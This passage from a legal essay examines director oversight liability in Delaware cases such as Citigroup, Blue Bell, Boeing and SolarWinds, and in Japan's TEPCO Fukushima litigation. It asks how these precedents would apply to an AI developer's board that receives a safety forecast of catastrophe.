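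Chandler accepted that some set of facts might support a claim of this kind. As an example of bad faith, he described a director who "consciously disregarded an obligation to be reasonably informed about the business and its risks". A board that refused to look at forecasts because it feared what they would contain might fit that description, but the shareholders' allegations did not show that Citigroup's board did.

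The only claim that survived concerned the departure terms of Charles Prince, the chief executive who had presided over the losses, and not the board's failure to predict the crash. According to the shareholders, the terms the board agreed in November 2007 gave him $68 million, along with an office, an assistant and a car with a driver for up to five years. In return he promised not to compete with the bank, disparage it or poach its staff, and gave up any legal claims against it. The shareholders called this corporate waste, meaning an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept it. Chandler could not tell from the agreement how much of the money was new or what Prince's promises were worth, so he let the claim proceed. A court can compare a payment with what the company got for it more easily than it can reconstruct the risk of a mortgage portfolio in 2006.

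### Goldman Sachs and SolarWinds

Goldman Sachs drew the opposite conclusion from the same market. In December 2006 its chief financial officer met the firm's mortgage traders and risk managers and decided that the firm was too exposed to subprime loans. The next year a committee of senior executives took positions that would gain if house prices fell, and when the market collapsed Goldman made more on those positions than it lost on its other holdings. Goldman's shareholders also sued its directors.

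In a negligence case, Goldman's foresight would have been evidence against Citigroup, just as the fact that one tugboat line supplied radios was evidence against the owners of the Hooper. It was not enough in the Citigroup suit, because proof that a careful rival saw the danger shows only that the defendants were less careful, and that did not make them liable.

The Goldman shareholders claimed that the board had rewarded reckless trading by linking pay to revenue. They cited debts of 25 times the firm's own capital, and alleged that the firm would have gone bankrupt in 2008 without money from the investor Warren Buffett and help from the government. They also complained that Goldman had sold mortgage securities to clients while betting that the same securities would fall. Glasscock (2011), in *In re The Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*, dismissed the case and dealt separately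 with illegal conduct and business risk.

Glasscock held that lawful but risky trades are not red flags, even if clients find them unethical. In a transaction called Abacus, however, Goldman had sold investors a mortgage product without disclosing that a hedge fund manager who had helped choose the mortgages was betting against it. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged the firm with fraud, and Goldman settled by paying a $535 million penalty and giving up $15 million in profit. Glasscock would not infer from this single transaction that the directors had wilfully ignored warnings. A plaintiff bringing an oversight claim must therefore always show the directors' bad faith, although lawyers sometimes describe the test as "breach of law or bad faith". Lawbreaking by the company helps to show bad faith but is not sufficient.

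Glasscock noted that the Court of Chancery had never definitively decided whether the oversight duty extends to business risk. He quoted Caremark, in which Allen wrote that a reporting system should inform directors about both the company's compliance with law and its "business performance". Glasscock left the question open because the Goldman directors would have met such a duty anyway. They had a risk committee and, by the shareholders' own account, knew about the mortgage trades. In a footnote, he wrote that a successful claim would need a board that deliberately set up no system for monitoring risk, or deliberately ignored signs that employees were taking risks that were improper on their face and not merely "bone-headed" in retrospect. The law firm Bayard (2011) thought the decision might end oversight claims based only on business risk.

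Shareholders tried again after a cyberattack on SolarWinds, which sold software that other organisations used to manage their computer systems. The Delaware Court of Chancery recounted in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* that around 2020 Russian hackers got into SolarWinds' systems and hid malicious code in its product, which harmed its customers and then the company's value. The shareholders made much stronger allegations of inattention than Citigroup's shareholders had. They said that the board did not discuss cybersecurity once in the two years before the attack, and that the committees responsible for it had not passed on the relevant information.

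Glasscock also heard this case and dismissed it in September 2022. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Addresses Board Responsibility Under Caremark for Cybersecurity Risk* (2022) gives his reasons. The directors had not allowed the company itself to break the law. They had ensured "at least a minimal reporting system" for risks, including cybersecurity. They had not ignored enough warnings to show that they consciously disregarded a known duty.

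Glasscock still did not rule out liability for failing to monitor business risk. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Court Decision Illuminates Contours of Director Oversight Liability* (2022), he could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which a bad-faith failure to do so would lead to liability, but he doubted whether an attack by criminals was connected closely enough to the board's conduct. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Chancery Court Rejects Caremark Liability for Failure to Oversee Cybersecurity Risk* (2022) reads the ruling as placing business risk under the business judgment rule even when that risk is central to the company. This goes further than Glasscock, who twice declined to decide the point. In May 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal for the reasons he had given, as SC Media (2023) reported, so the question remains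 open, though no plaintiff has yet succeeded on business risk alone.

### Should the distinction between law and business matter?

Critics can object to this line of cases without asking judges to second-guess how much risk a company takes. Courts defer to directors' decisions because directors weigh risks and returns better than judges do, but a board that never discusses its main danger has made no judgment to defer to. The bad-faith requirement already protects directors who were honestly mistaken. If a shareholder can prove that directors knew they should be watching a danger and chose not to, it is hard to see why liability should also depend on whether the danger was a fine or a cyberattack.

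The distinction also makes Delaware courts' scrutiny of boards, and so directors' exposure, depend on how quickly legislators act. Old hazards such as contaminated food have detailed rules, while new ones often have none, even when the hazard is large. In the tugboat case, by contrast, Hand refused to let a backward industry decide how much care it owed.

The judges reply that a director has no discretion to break the law. When a court asks whether he tried to prevent lawbreaking, it applies a standard that somebody else has set. No such standard separates acceptable from excessive risk, so the court would have to set one itself after the loss. Glasscock added in the Goldman footnote that plaintiffs could redescribe almost any careless decision as a failure to monitor. If courts freely allowed this, exculpation clauses would be worthless and good candidates might refuse to serve as directors.

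The reply is convincing for Citigroup, whose directors had a functioning committee and whose shareholders wanted a court to decide that the bank had held too many mortgages. It is less convincing for SolarWinds, because a judge can ask whether a board discussed cybersecurity in two years without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Glasscock's footnote seems to concede that total neglect of business risk could be bad faith, which would make the distinction a matter of proof rather than a categorical rule. But he demanded very little of the SolarWinds board, since a reporting system that produced no discussion of the company's most obvious danger for two years was enough to defeat the inference of bad faith.

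### Where a forecast of AI catastrophe fits

No Delaware court has had to classify a forecast of AI catastrophe. The classification would depend partly on what the staff had predicted and partly on what the law required when the board voted.

The forecast would concern legal risk if the release itself were unlawful, for instance because an AI safety statute forbade it or required a test that the company had skipped. A 5 percent chance that a lawful release will end in disaster is different, because a release does not violate a statute merely because it may cause harm. In that case, the court would ask what the directors knew when they acted.

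Negligence complicates the distinction in Citigroup between business risk and illegal conduct, because a release that fails the Hand formula is a wrong against the people it injures. A plaintiff could argue that a board which knowingly approves one is seeking profit by violating the law. Judges would probably resist, since most large business failures expose a company to some lawsuit and the distinction would disappear. The difficult case is a board whose lawyers advise that the release would be negligent and which goes ahead because the expected profit exceeds the expected damages. Neither Chandler nor Glasscock faced such a case. Glasscock did write in the Goldman case that "Illegal corporate conduct is not loyal corporate conduct", but he was discussing fraud and similar offences.

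If the predicted disaster involved a criminal using the model, say to attack a power grid, the directors would cite SolarWinds. In that case, criminals had used the company's product to reach its customers, and Glasscock doubted that the board was closely enough connected to the harm. The developer's shareholders could answer that the SolarWinds board had received no estimate of the risk, whereas the developer's board had been told that misuse was likely and given a probability.

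There is a good argument that a catastrophe is neither kind of risk. Chandler defined risk as the chance that an investment's return will differ from what the investor expected. That definition suits a mortgage portfolio but fits poorly with an event that could kill large numbers of people who have invested nothing. His reason for leaving directors alone, that investors gain from bold decisions, hardly applies to those people. But Delaware judges have so far worked with two categories, and a lawful activity that goes wrong falls into business risk by default.

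The remaining route is Glasscock's extreme hypothetical. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, argues that an AI application could plausibly qualify. It suggests that a court might treat a danger as critical even without binding law if the company relies heavily on the activity, the danger is widespread, and non-binding standards point to a duty to act. A company that does little except train AI models would easily meet the first condition. The argument's weakness is that these conditions come from a case the shareholders lost, even though cybersecurity was about as critical for that company as a danger can be.

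A forecast's source would matter as well. Chandler discounted the subprime warnings partly because they were public statements about a whole market. Published surveys of AI researchers and prediction market prices would have the same weakness, since they seldom concern one company's next model. A paper about that model by the company's own safety staff, delivered to the directors before they vote, is a far more specific warning than anything in the Citigroup complaint. It would make it much harder for the directors to deny that they knew of the danger, but it would not show that anyone was breaking the law. On Chandler's reasoning, directors who read it, discussed it and went ahead would still win.

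## Blue Bell and Boeing: boards that did not monitor safety

In 2019, a shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries won a ruling that made the oversight duty a more serious threat to directors. The shareholder won partly because selling contaminated food is illegal, whereas Citigroup's shareholders had lost partly because a bank can legally buy bad mortgages.

### Listeria in the ice cream

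Members of the Kruse family had run Blue Bell, a private company, for decades. Inspectors found problems with its factories between 2009 and 2013. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill people with weak immune systems, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*. In February 2015 the company recalled some of its products. The directors first discussed the problem when they met two days later.

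Three people died in the outbreak. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, shut down production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept a private investment that diluted existing shareholders.

The test results were much like forecasts, because listeria in a factory makes illness more likely without proving that any particular tub of ice cream will make someone ill. Blue Bell's executives had these warnings for about two years, but the board's minutes record no discussion of them.

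Nobody disputed that the company had sanitation manuals, paid for outside tests and audits, and answered to federal and state inspectors. The directors argued that the shareholder was only complaining about how well these systems had worked, which is not enough for an oversight claim. The Court of Chancery agreed and dismissed the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because the manuals and audits served the managers, while the board had no way of its own to learn about food safety. According to Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the board had no committee responsible for the subject, no rule requiring managers to report on it regularly, and no mention of the positive tests in its minutes.

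Nominal compliance with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules did not protect the directors either, as Spivey, Phillips and Pryor explained in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019). The rules applied to the factories, and directors could not tell from the rules' existence whether the factories followed them.

Chief Justice Leo Strine, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that Blue Bell made a single food product and could survive only if consumers trusted it to be safe. Food safety was therefore "mission critical", so central to the company that the board itself had to monitor it. Strine left directors wide discretion over the form of a monitoring system, but they had to make a good-faith effort to have one.

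Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed the law. Pickle (2021), in *Not Everyone Is Screaming for Ice Cream*, reads it as imposing a heightened duty to monitor. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) treats it as the Caremark test applied to unusual facts. Plaintiffs must still show bad faith, but judges have become more willing to infer it from board minutes that never mention the company's most important danger, which in practice helps plaintiffs a good deal.

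The shareholder also accused the chief executive, Paul Kruse, and another executive of ignoring the contamination. That claim could proceed only if enough directors were unable to judge Kruse impartially, and the lower court had found the shareholder one director short. The Supreme Court disagreed about W.J. Rankin, a retired executive who owed his long career at Blue Bell to the Kruse family. A local fundraising campaign had also led to a building being named after him, and Strine thought this might affect his vote.

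At this stage the court had to take the shareholder's account as true, and it decided only that the suit could continue. The parties then settled for $60 million, so no judge found that Blue Bell's directors had acted in bad faith.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight software that relied on a single faulty sensor forced the nose down. Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots or regulators. The company lost billions of dollars, and its shareholders sued the directors and several officers.

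Before suing, the shareholders used their inspection right to obtain more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, held that, given the size of this disclosure, she could infer that any evidence helpful to the board but missing from the documents did not exist. So a board that had discussed safety without recording it would have been in the same position as one that had never discussed it.

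No board committee at Boeing was responsible for airplane safety, and no committee's charter mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk but focused on financial reporting and compliance. Several airlines, including Delta, United and Southwest, had board safety committees. A former Boeing director who retired in 2011 had said the "board doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The shareholders also described a long history of trouble with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which flagged twenty safety violations at Boeing between 2000 and 2020 and three at its rival Airbus. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million and improve its compliance.

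Unlike Blue Bell, a one-product company, Boeing had several lines of business. Commercial aircraft brought in about 62 percent of its revenue in 2017, and the rest came from areas such as defence. Zurn still treated the safety of Boeing's airliners as mission-critical.

The board responded slowly to the Lion Air crash. It held a call on 23 November, almost four weeks later, and joining was optional for directors. Draft talking points for the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, cast doubt on press reports that the software had played a part. In February 2019 the directors decided to put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs, and the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed the next month.

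In December 2018, FAA staff forecast that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about fifteen fatal crashes over its lifetime. A congressional committee disclosed the estimate a year later. Boeing's own engineers could have made a similar estimate, and a board that had opened an inquiry after the Lion Air crash would have had good reason to ask for one.

According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), the court let shareholders pursue two kinds of oversight claim against Boeing's directors. It found they had adequately alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety in the years before the Lion Air crash, and that it ignored that crash, a red flag, in the months before the second one.

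Zurn dismissed the claims against the officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing the officers. The case therefore continued against the outside directors but not against the officers, who knew the most about the software.

In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors asked Zurn to clarify her ruling. They stressed that she had seen only part of the record at an early stage, and said they were confident of the outcome once she had all of it. The parties settled in November 2021, so she never had to decide. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. By comparison, Boeing had agreed that January to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation to end a federal prosecution over the MAX.

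In the settlement, Boeing also agreed to maintain a board committee on aerospace safety, to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

### Massey Energy and McDonald's

Shareholders accused the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing of inattention, whereas shareholders of Massey Energy, a coal company, accused its board of tolerating lawbreaking because it was profitable. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive, Don Blankenship, dominated the board, knowingly flouted mine safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs.

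Massey then agreed to sell itself to a rival, and the shareholders asked the Court of Chancery to stop the sale. In 2011 Strine, then a judge of that court, refused, but he thought the shareholders could plead a claim that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith. Breaking the safety laws might have been profitable even after the fines, but a loyal director may not seek profit that way. Directors cannot use the Hand formula to justify skipping a precaution that a statute requires.

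The Massey shareholders got nothing from this ruling. The sale ended their ownership of Massey shares, and in 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed their claims because they could no longer sue on the company's behalf. Directors of an AI developer that sold itself after a disaster might escape such claims in the same way.

In the McDonald's case, shareholders alleged that the company's former head of human resources had ignored complaints of sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the claim and held that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. The head of human resources must watch for harassment and report red flags to his superiors, but he need not monitor food safety. A chief executive's area is the whole company. About five weeks later the same court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors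 because they had responded when the warnings reached them.

### How oversight claims usually fare

Few oversight claims get as far as those against Blue Bell and Boeing. Zurn wrote in 2021 that showing that a majority of directors might be liable for oversight failures is "extremely difficult". When she dismissed a later suit against Boeing in 2026, she cited more than a dozen oversight suits that Delaware judges had thrown out, including cases against Capital One, Marriott and Qualcomm. Her list doesn't show how often such suits succeed, since a judge who is dismissing a case naturally looks for others like it. The few suits that survived after Blue Bell included the earlier Boeing case and suits over a cancer drug trial at Clovis Oncology, unsafe syringes at AmerisourceBergen and opioid sales at Walmart. Each involved a possible breach of a specific law or regulation.

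Trials are rarer still. On 16 July 2025 an $8 billion suit against directors and officers of Meta, over Facebook's breaches of a privacy order from federal regulators, came to trial in Delaware. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, called it perhaps the first oversight trial to involve a director of a public company, almost thirty years after Caremark. The defendants settled on the second day for $190 million. So the rulings that worry directors most are nearly all refusals to dismiss, and the money came from settlements. Settlements of this size matter to directors, but they show little about how a judge would weigh the evidence after a full trial.

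### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Everyone survived. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and had not put them back or recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again and the case went to the same judge, which gave Delaware an unusual chance to test its own rule.

Zurn (2026) dismissed the claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* in August 2026. By then she had joined the Delaware Supreme Court and was sitting in the lower court to finish the case. Her two Boeing rulings are useful to compare because the company and the danger were much the same, but the boards' habits differed.

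| | Before the Lion Air crash | Before the door plug blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee on airplane safety | None | Yes, with independent expert members |
| Safety at board meetings | No regular discussion | On the agenda at every meeting |
| News of serious incidents | At management's discretion | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Response to known problems | After the crash, put off an investigation | Received regular updates on corrective plans |
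| Outcome | Claims survived, then a $237.5 million settlement | Claims dismissed |

The shareholders filled ninety-five pages with warnings from the board's own papers, including ones about inexperienced workers, faulty parts from a supplier and debris left inside aircraft. Zurn refused to treat thorough reporting to the board as evidence of disloyalty. She quoted Boeing's lawyers, who had written that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She called the warnings yellow flags. Many concerned ordinary business risk, and others did not identify the violation or were unrelated to the missing bolts.

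The shareholders' best evidence was about record-keeping. Boeing's employees had been wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, which is a matter of legal compliance. In 2023 the board's audit committee learned that the rate had held steady since 2021 and that management's efforts had not meaningfully improved it. Zurn reasoned that management had been trying to fix the problem, with new training and a search for the causes, and that the reports did not require the board to step in. That correctly applies a test that requires bad faith, but it is generous to directors, who can see a remedy fail for two years and still avoid liability as long as someone is working on the problem.

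She also rejected a claim, modelled on Massey, that the board had approved production targets it knew Boeing could not meet safely and lawfully. The shareholders had themselves alleged in their complaint that Boeing pushed those targets back when problems arose, which counted in the directors' favour.

In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and colleagues advise boards to have clear committee mandates, channels for escalating bad news and written records of follow-up. They represented Boeing in the case, but their advice follows from the ruling. Boeing's victory was incomplete, because a federal court in Virginia has let shareholders proceed with claims based on the company's disclosures, which they can pursue without proving an oversight failure.

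### Applying the test to an AI developer

Model safety is probably mission-critical for a company that does little but train and sell AI models. Like Blue Bell, such a company depends on one kind of product, and a catastrophe traced to one of its models could put it out of business. But Blue Bell's ice cream harmed the people who bought it, which gave customers reason to leave. A model that helps a stranger build a weapon may still serve its paying customers well, so the board would see no warning in sales figures. The board therefore needs a separate channel for safety information even more, but Strine's reasoning about customers' trust applies less well.

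Meson, an in-house lawyer at an investment bank, argued in June 2026 that boards of companies adopting AI tools must oversee AI directly wherever it bears on a core business or compliance risk. He regards this as a question of process, so directors need not understand how a language model produces its answers. He also argues that the voluntary risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, is becoming the practical measure of good governance. A plaintiff could use the framework to show what a sensible reporting system looks like. But failing to follow it would not by itself break the law, and the door plug ruling shows how much Delaware judges still care about that difference.

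The FDA regulated Blue Bell's factories and the FAA certified Boeing's aircraft, but no federal agency licenses AI models for release. The closest thing to a food safety code for frontier developers is state law, especially the California statute in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A board that never asks whether the company is following its framework looks much like Blue Bell's. Its shareholders could argue that it failed to monitor compliance with positive law, which the SolarWinds shareholders could not.

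A safety team's forecast fits this test less easily. Suppose the board receives the paper with the 5 percent estimate and takes no action. Under the door plug ruling, a red flag must warn that the company is breaking the law or is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". The quoted words seem to cover a catastrophe that involves no lawbreaking. But a company with a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster is not obviously headed for one, and elsewhere in the opinion Zurn quoted a 2024 decision that would require obvious violations of law. A judge could easily treat the forecast as a warning of general risk. The shareholders would have a much stronger case if the paper also said that the release would breach the company's published framework.

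The forecast would also have to match the disaster. Zurn required a red flag to point to the kind of harm that followed, and reports about loose tools did not help shareholders who sued after a Boeing aircraft lost a door plug. A warning that criminals might use a model to design a virus would be weak evidence in a suit over a power failure that the model caused by itself.

The case against Clovis Oncology may be the nearest precedent. The company had no drug on the market, and its future depended on one still in trials. Shareholders alleged that the directors saw reports that managers were counting results the trial's rules excluded, and did nothing. The Court of Chancery let the claim proceed in 2019. An AI developer whose executives reported better safety results than its testing protocol allowed would raise a similar problem, especially if the law required the protocol.

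The records that would show good faith are mostly ordinary. A committee charter would name model safety, and the committee would receive test results, incidents and departures from the framework on a fixed schedule, whether or not executives thought them worth mentioning. Its papers would show who was responsible for each problem and whether the problem persisted. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* advises boards to show in their minutes, in summary, that directors discussed a problem, asked questions and directed action. Evidence that a safety finding had delayed a release would be better still, given how much Boeing's delays helped its directors.

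Delaware's 2025 limits on shareholders' access to records barely affect claims like the one against Blue Bell's directors. Shareholders can still obtain the board's minutes and papers, and such claims rely on the lack of evidence in those records that the board monitored safety.

Executives also control how the board sees a forecast. If the head of safety forecasts a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and an executive reduces it to a yellow box among forty others on a quarterly risk chart, a court will probably treat the box as the kind of general warning that did not help Boeing's shareholders. The directors would face less risk of liability because they never saw the number, but the executive who removed it would face more.

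## TEPCO: a tsunami forecast and a 13 trillion yen judgment

Staff at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and gave the full figures to one senior executive. He decided to have outside experts study the question first. In March 2011, before they had finished, a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. In 2022, a Tokyo court ordered four former directors to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen, about $97 billion. A higher court overturned the order in 2025.

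The TEPCO case is the closest precedent for a suit over a forecast of AI catastrophe, because the courts had to decide whether directors must act on a numerical forecast that some competent scientists believed and others doubted. The shareholders brought a derivative suit for breach of the duty of care and had to prove negligence, not bad faith. The judges therefore had to decide whether careful directors would have acted, a question Delaware judges seldom reach.

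### The 2002 assessment

After the 1995 Kobe earthquake, the Japanese government created the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion to collect seismologists' findings and give the public a single official view. In July 2002 the headquarters published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off the Pacific coast, from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo. The Tokyo High Court recounted this history in its 2025 judgment, which the Courts of Japan published in full.

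The assessment concerned tsunami earthquakes, which raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. It treated the sea floor beside the Japan Trench, where one plate slides under another, as a single zone. It estimated a 20 percent chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 somewhere in the zone within 30 years, and a 6 percent chance of one in any particular stretch of about 200 kilometres, such as the one off Fukushima.

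The 20 percent came from a short calculation. The seismologists counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and assumed that the next was equally likely in any year. That gives 0.0075 earthquakes a year, and the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − e^(−0.0075 × 30) ≈ 0.20

None of the three earthquakes had happened off Fukushima, but the seismologists included that stretch because the plate boundary had the same broad structure from north to south. One of them suspected that the 1611 earthquake had happened further north, off Hokkaido. The panel's chairman placed it off Sanriku, and remarked that a lower count would reduce the probability and weaken the warning. Counting two earthquakes instead of three lowers the probability from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

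The Cabinet Office, which coordinates disaster planning, would have preferred not to publish the assessment. It doubted that the forecast could justify heavy spending on places with no recorded tsunami earthquake. It settled for a sentence in the preface warning that the figures contained errors because data on past earthquakes were scarce, and that disaster planners should bear this in mind.

In March 2003 the headquarters graded the reliability of its own forecasts from A to D. It gave this one an A for magnitude and a C, meaning "rather low", for both location and probability. Only two of its eighteen forecasts had a lower grade for probability. The headquarters added that the grades did not indicate how imminent the danger was.

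TEPCO relied on a different method, which the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published five months before the assessment. The method included no source of tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima, so TEPCO expected waves of up to 5.7 metres. Of the 29 members of the committee behind the method, 17 worked for power companies, their affiliates or their consultants, and three more worked for the industry's research institute. The High Court found no evidence of bias and noted that the American nuclear regulator had ranked the method among the most advanced in the world.

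The Japanese regulator asked TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate the tsunami that the new assessment implied. A TEPCO engineer argued against doing so for about 40 minutes. The company later told the regulator that it would treat the assessment as one possibility in a long-running research project, and the regulator did not object. TEPCO did not make the calculation for another five and a half years.

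### The 15.7-metre wave

In 2006 the regulator told nuclear operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's civil engineers expected the reviewers to insist on the 2002 assessment, since one of them strongly supported it. In January 2008 the engineers commissioned the calculation. The consultants took a model of the 1896 earthquake, moved it south to the sea off Fukushima and chose the conditions that would be worst for the plant. The calculation produced a wave of up to 15.707 metres above the plant's reference sea level. The buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above that level, and their emergency power equipment was on the ground floors or in the basements.

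The executives learned of the danger at different times and in different detail:

| Date | Who was there | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2008 | Tsunehisa Katsumata, then president, and the four other future defendants | A slide giving a wave of 7.7 metres "or more", with no discussion in the minutes |
| 10 June 2008 | Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division | The 15.7-metre figure, expert opinion and possible defences, in a briefing of over 90 minutes |
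| Early August 2008 | Ichiro Takekuro, head of the nuclear division | Muto's report that the calculation had produced a high wave and that he wanted a study |
| 11 February 2009 | Katsumata, by then chairman, Masataka Shimizu, the president, and Takekuro | A manager's remark that some people thought a wave of about 14 metres possible |

Engineers gave Muto a thorough briefing in June. They told him that keeping the water out with a wall alone would require a 10-metre wall on top of the 10-metre-high ground. They showed him a survey in which six seismologists had given the 2002 assessment an average weight of 60 percent, against 40 percent for the view that tsunami earthquakes would recur only where they had struck before. They also showed him a graph, produced with a method still under development, that put the yearly chance of a wave reaching the main buildings of reactor 6, which stood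 on higher ground, at between one in 100,000 and one in a million. One engineer said that the assessment had no clear basis but that nobody could refute it scientifically, and that TEPCO would have to adopt it to pass the review.

On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the assessment. TEPCO would meanwhile complete the recheck with the old method, and later build whatever defences the study called for. Staff expected the revised method in about three years. In a paper for other power companies that August, they wrote that TEPCO would probably never be able to reject the assessment entirely, and so should take whatever measures it could in the meantime. Someone at one of those companies, Japan Atomic Power, asked whether the delay was acceptable. The company went along with the plan for the recheck, but finished an embankment and some flood doors at its own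 Tokai plant by September 2009.

Nobody at the February 2009 meeting asked where the 14-metre figure came from. The Society of Civil Engineers' committee was still gathering evidence when it met on 2 March 2011, nine days before the tsunami.

### The judgment against four executives

TEPCO's auditors declined to sue, so shareholders sued in March 2012. Ten years later the Tokyo District Court found that all five defendants had breached their duty of care and that four of them had caused the company's loss.

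The judges first had to decide whether the assessment was reliable enough to bind the directors. According to the detailed contents of the judgment, published by the Courts of Japan (2022), they examined who had compiled the assessment and how the discussion had gone, then considered each objection, including the C grade, the rival method, the disagreement among seismologists and government planners' decision not to use it. Four specialists, including a former chairman of the committee that had approved the assessment, had submitted critical opinions. The court still concluded that the forecast was scientifically credible and that the directors had been required to order defences promptly.

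The stakes influenced how much the court expected of the four executives. It wrote that a nuclear accident "could lead to the collapse of our nation", as translated in The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The court found that they had put off decisions instead of taking the necessary measures, and that they "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety".

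The shareholders also had to show that some precaution would have prevented the accident. A seawall might not have been finished in time. The court relied instead on making the main buildings and the rooms with critical equipment watertight. It concluded that engineers could have thought of this before 2011, that it would probably have worked, and that there was time to do it after 2008. The shareholders estimated that the work would take about two years.

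Timing also explains why Akio Komori did not have to pay. He joined the board in 2010, and the court dated his breach from about July of that year. Orders given then would probably have come too late to prevent the accident, so his breach had not caused it.

The other four, Katsumata, Shimizu, Takekuro and Muto, were jointly liable for three losses to TEPCO:

| Loss | Trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Decommissioning the reactors and treating contaminated water | 1.6150 |
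| Compensation to victims | 7.0834 |
| Decontamination and storage of waste | 4.6226 |
| Total | 13.3210 |

The shareholders had asked for 22 trillion yen. The judgment also carried interest of 5 percent a year, or about 670 billion yen annually. The four retired executives were not expected to pay the full amount, and Fortune cited a Kyodo report that they would pay as far as their assets allowed. The money would have gone to TEPCO.

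### Why the High Court reversed it

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court dismissed all the claims, including those against the heir of Katsumata, who had died the previous October. It accepted some of the shareholders' arguments, including that liability did not require the directors to have foreseen a wave as large as the one that came, because anything slightly above 10 metres could have knocked out the power. It also agreed that leading researchers had compiled the assessment and that nuclear operators should have respected it.

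The High Court then held that directors had to act only if the forecast was good enough to justify shutting down the plant. It reasoned that directors who knew enough to be obliged to build defences quickly would also have known that a wave could arrive during construction. Running the reactors for those years would have meant accepting a possible catastrophe, so the only adequate order was to shut the plant down until the work was done.

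The court described a shutdown as very costly. No law required one, so TEPCO would have had to shut the plant down voluntarily. The same calculation showed flooding at the sister plant, Fukushima Daini, which would have had to close too. The two plants met about 23 percent of demand in TEPCO's area. Fuel for thermal power stations cost 6.9 to 11.2 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 yen for nuclear fuel. TEPCO would have had to persuade regulators, local governments and a neighbouring power company, and eventually raise prices. The court concluded that the evidence for a shutdown had to be strong enough to convince people who cared about its cost as well as those who feared an accident.

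The 2002 assessment did not meet that test. The judges cited its C grade, the warning in its preface, its thin reasoning for including Fukushima, and the fact that national planners and two prefectures had not used it for that stretch of sea. In a second survey, in 2008, eight seismologists gave about 33 percent of the weight to no tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima, 29 percent to smaller ones than in the north, and 39 percent to ones just as large. The regulator had never insisted on using the 2002 assessment. Nobody, not even the engineers who wanted defences, had thought a wave was imminent or suggested closing the plant.

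Some of these points are weaker than others. The judges themselves said that the regulator's silence followed TEPCO's resistance in 2002, and that whether the regulator had acted properly was a separate matter. The survey can also support the opposite conclusion, since respondents gave two-thirds of the weight to tsunami earthquakes of some size off Fukushima.

The High Court also rejected the argument about watertight doors. It said that before 2011, engineers protected nuclear plants by keeping water off the site and used watertight doors only as a supplement. TEPCO would therefore have responded to a forecast of several metres of water by planning walls and breakwaters first. This is a strong point against the District Court, because doors are easy to think of after seeing which rooms flooded. The embankment and doors at Tokai are evidence against the High Court's view, although it found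 the doors there inadequate and doubted that the company had built them because it believed the forecast.

The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court (Hamabe, *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, July 2025). The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

### The criminal acquittals and the claims against the state

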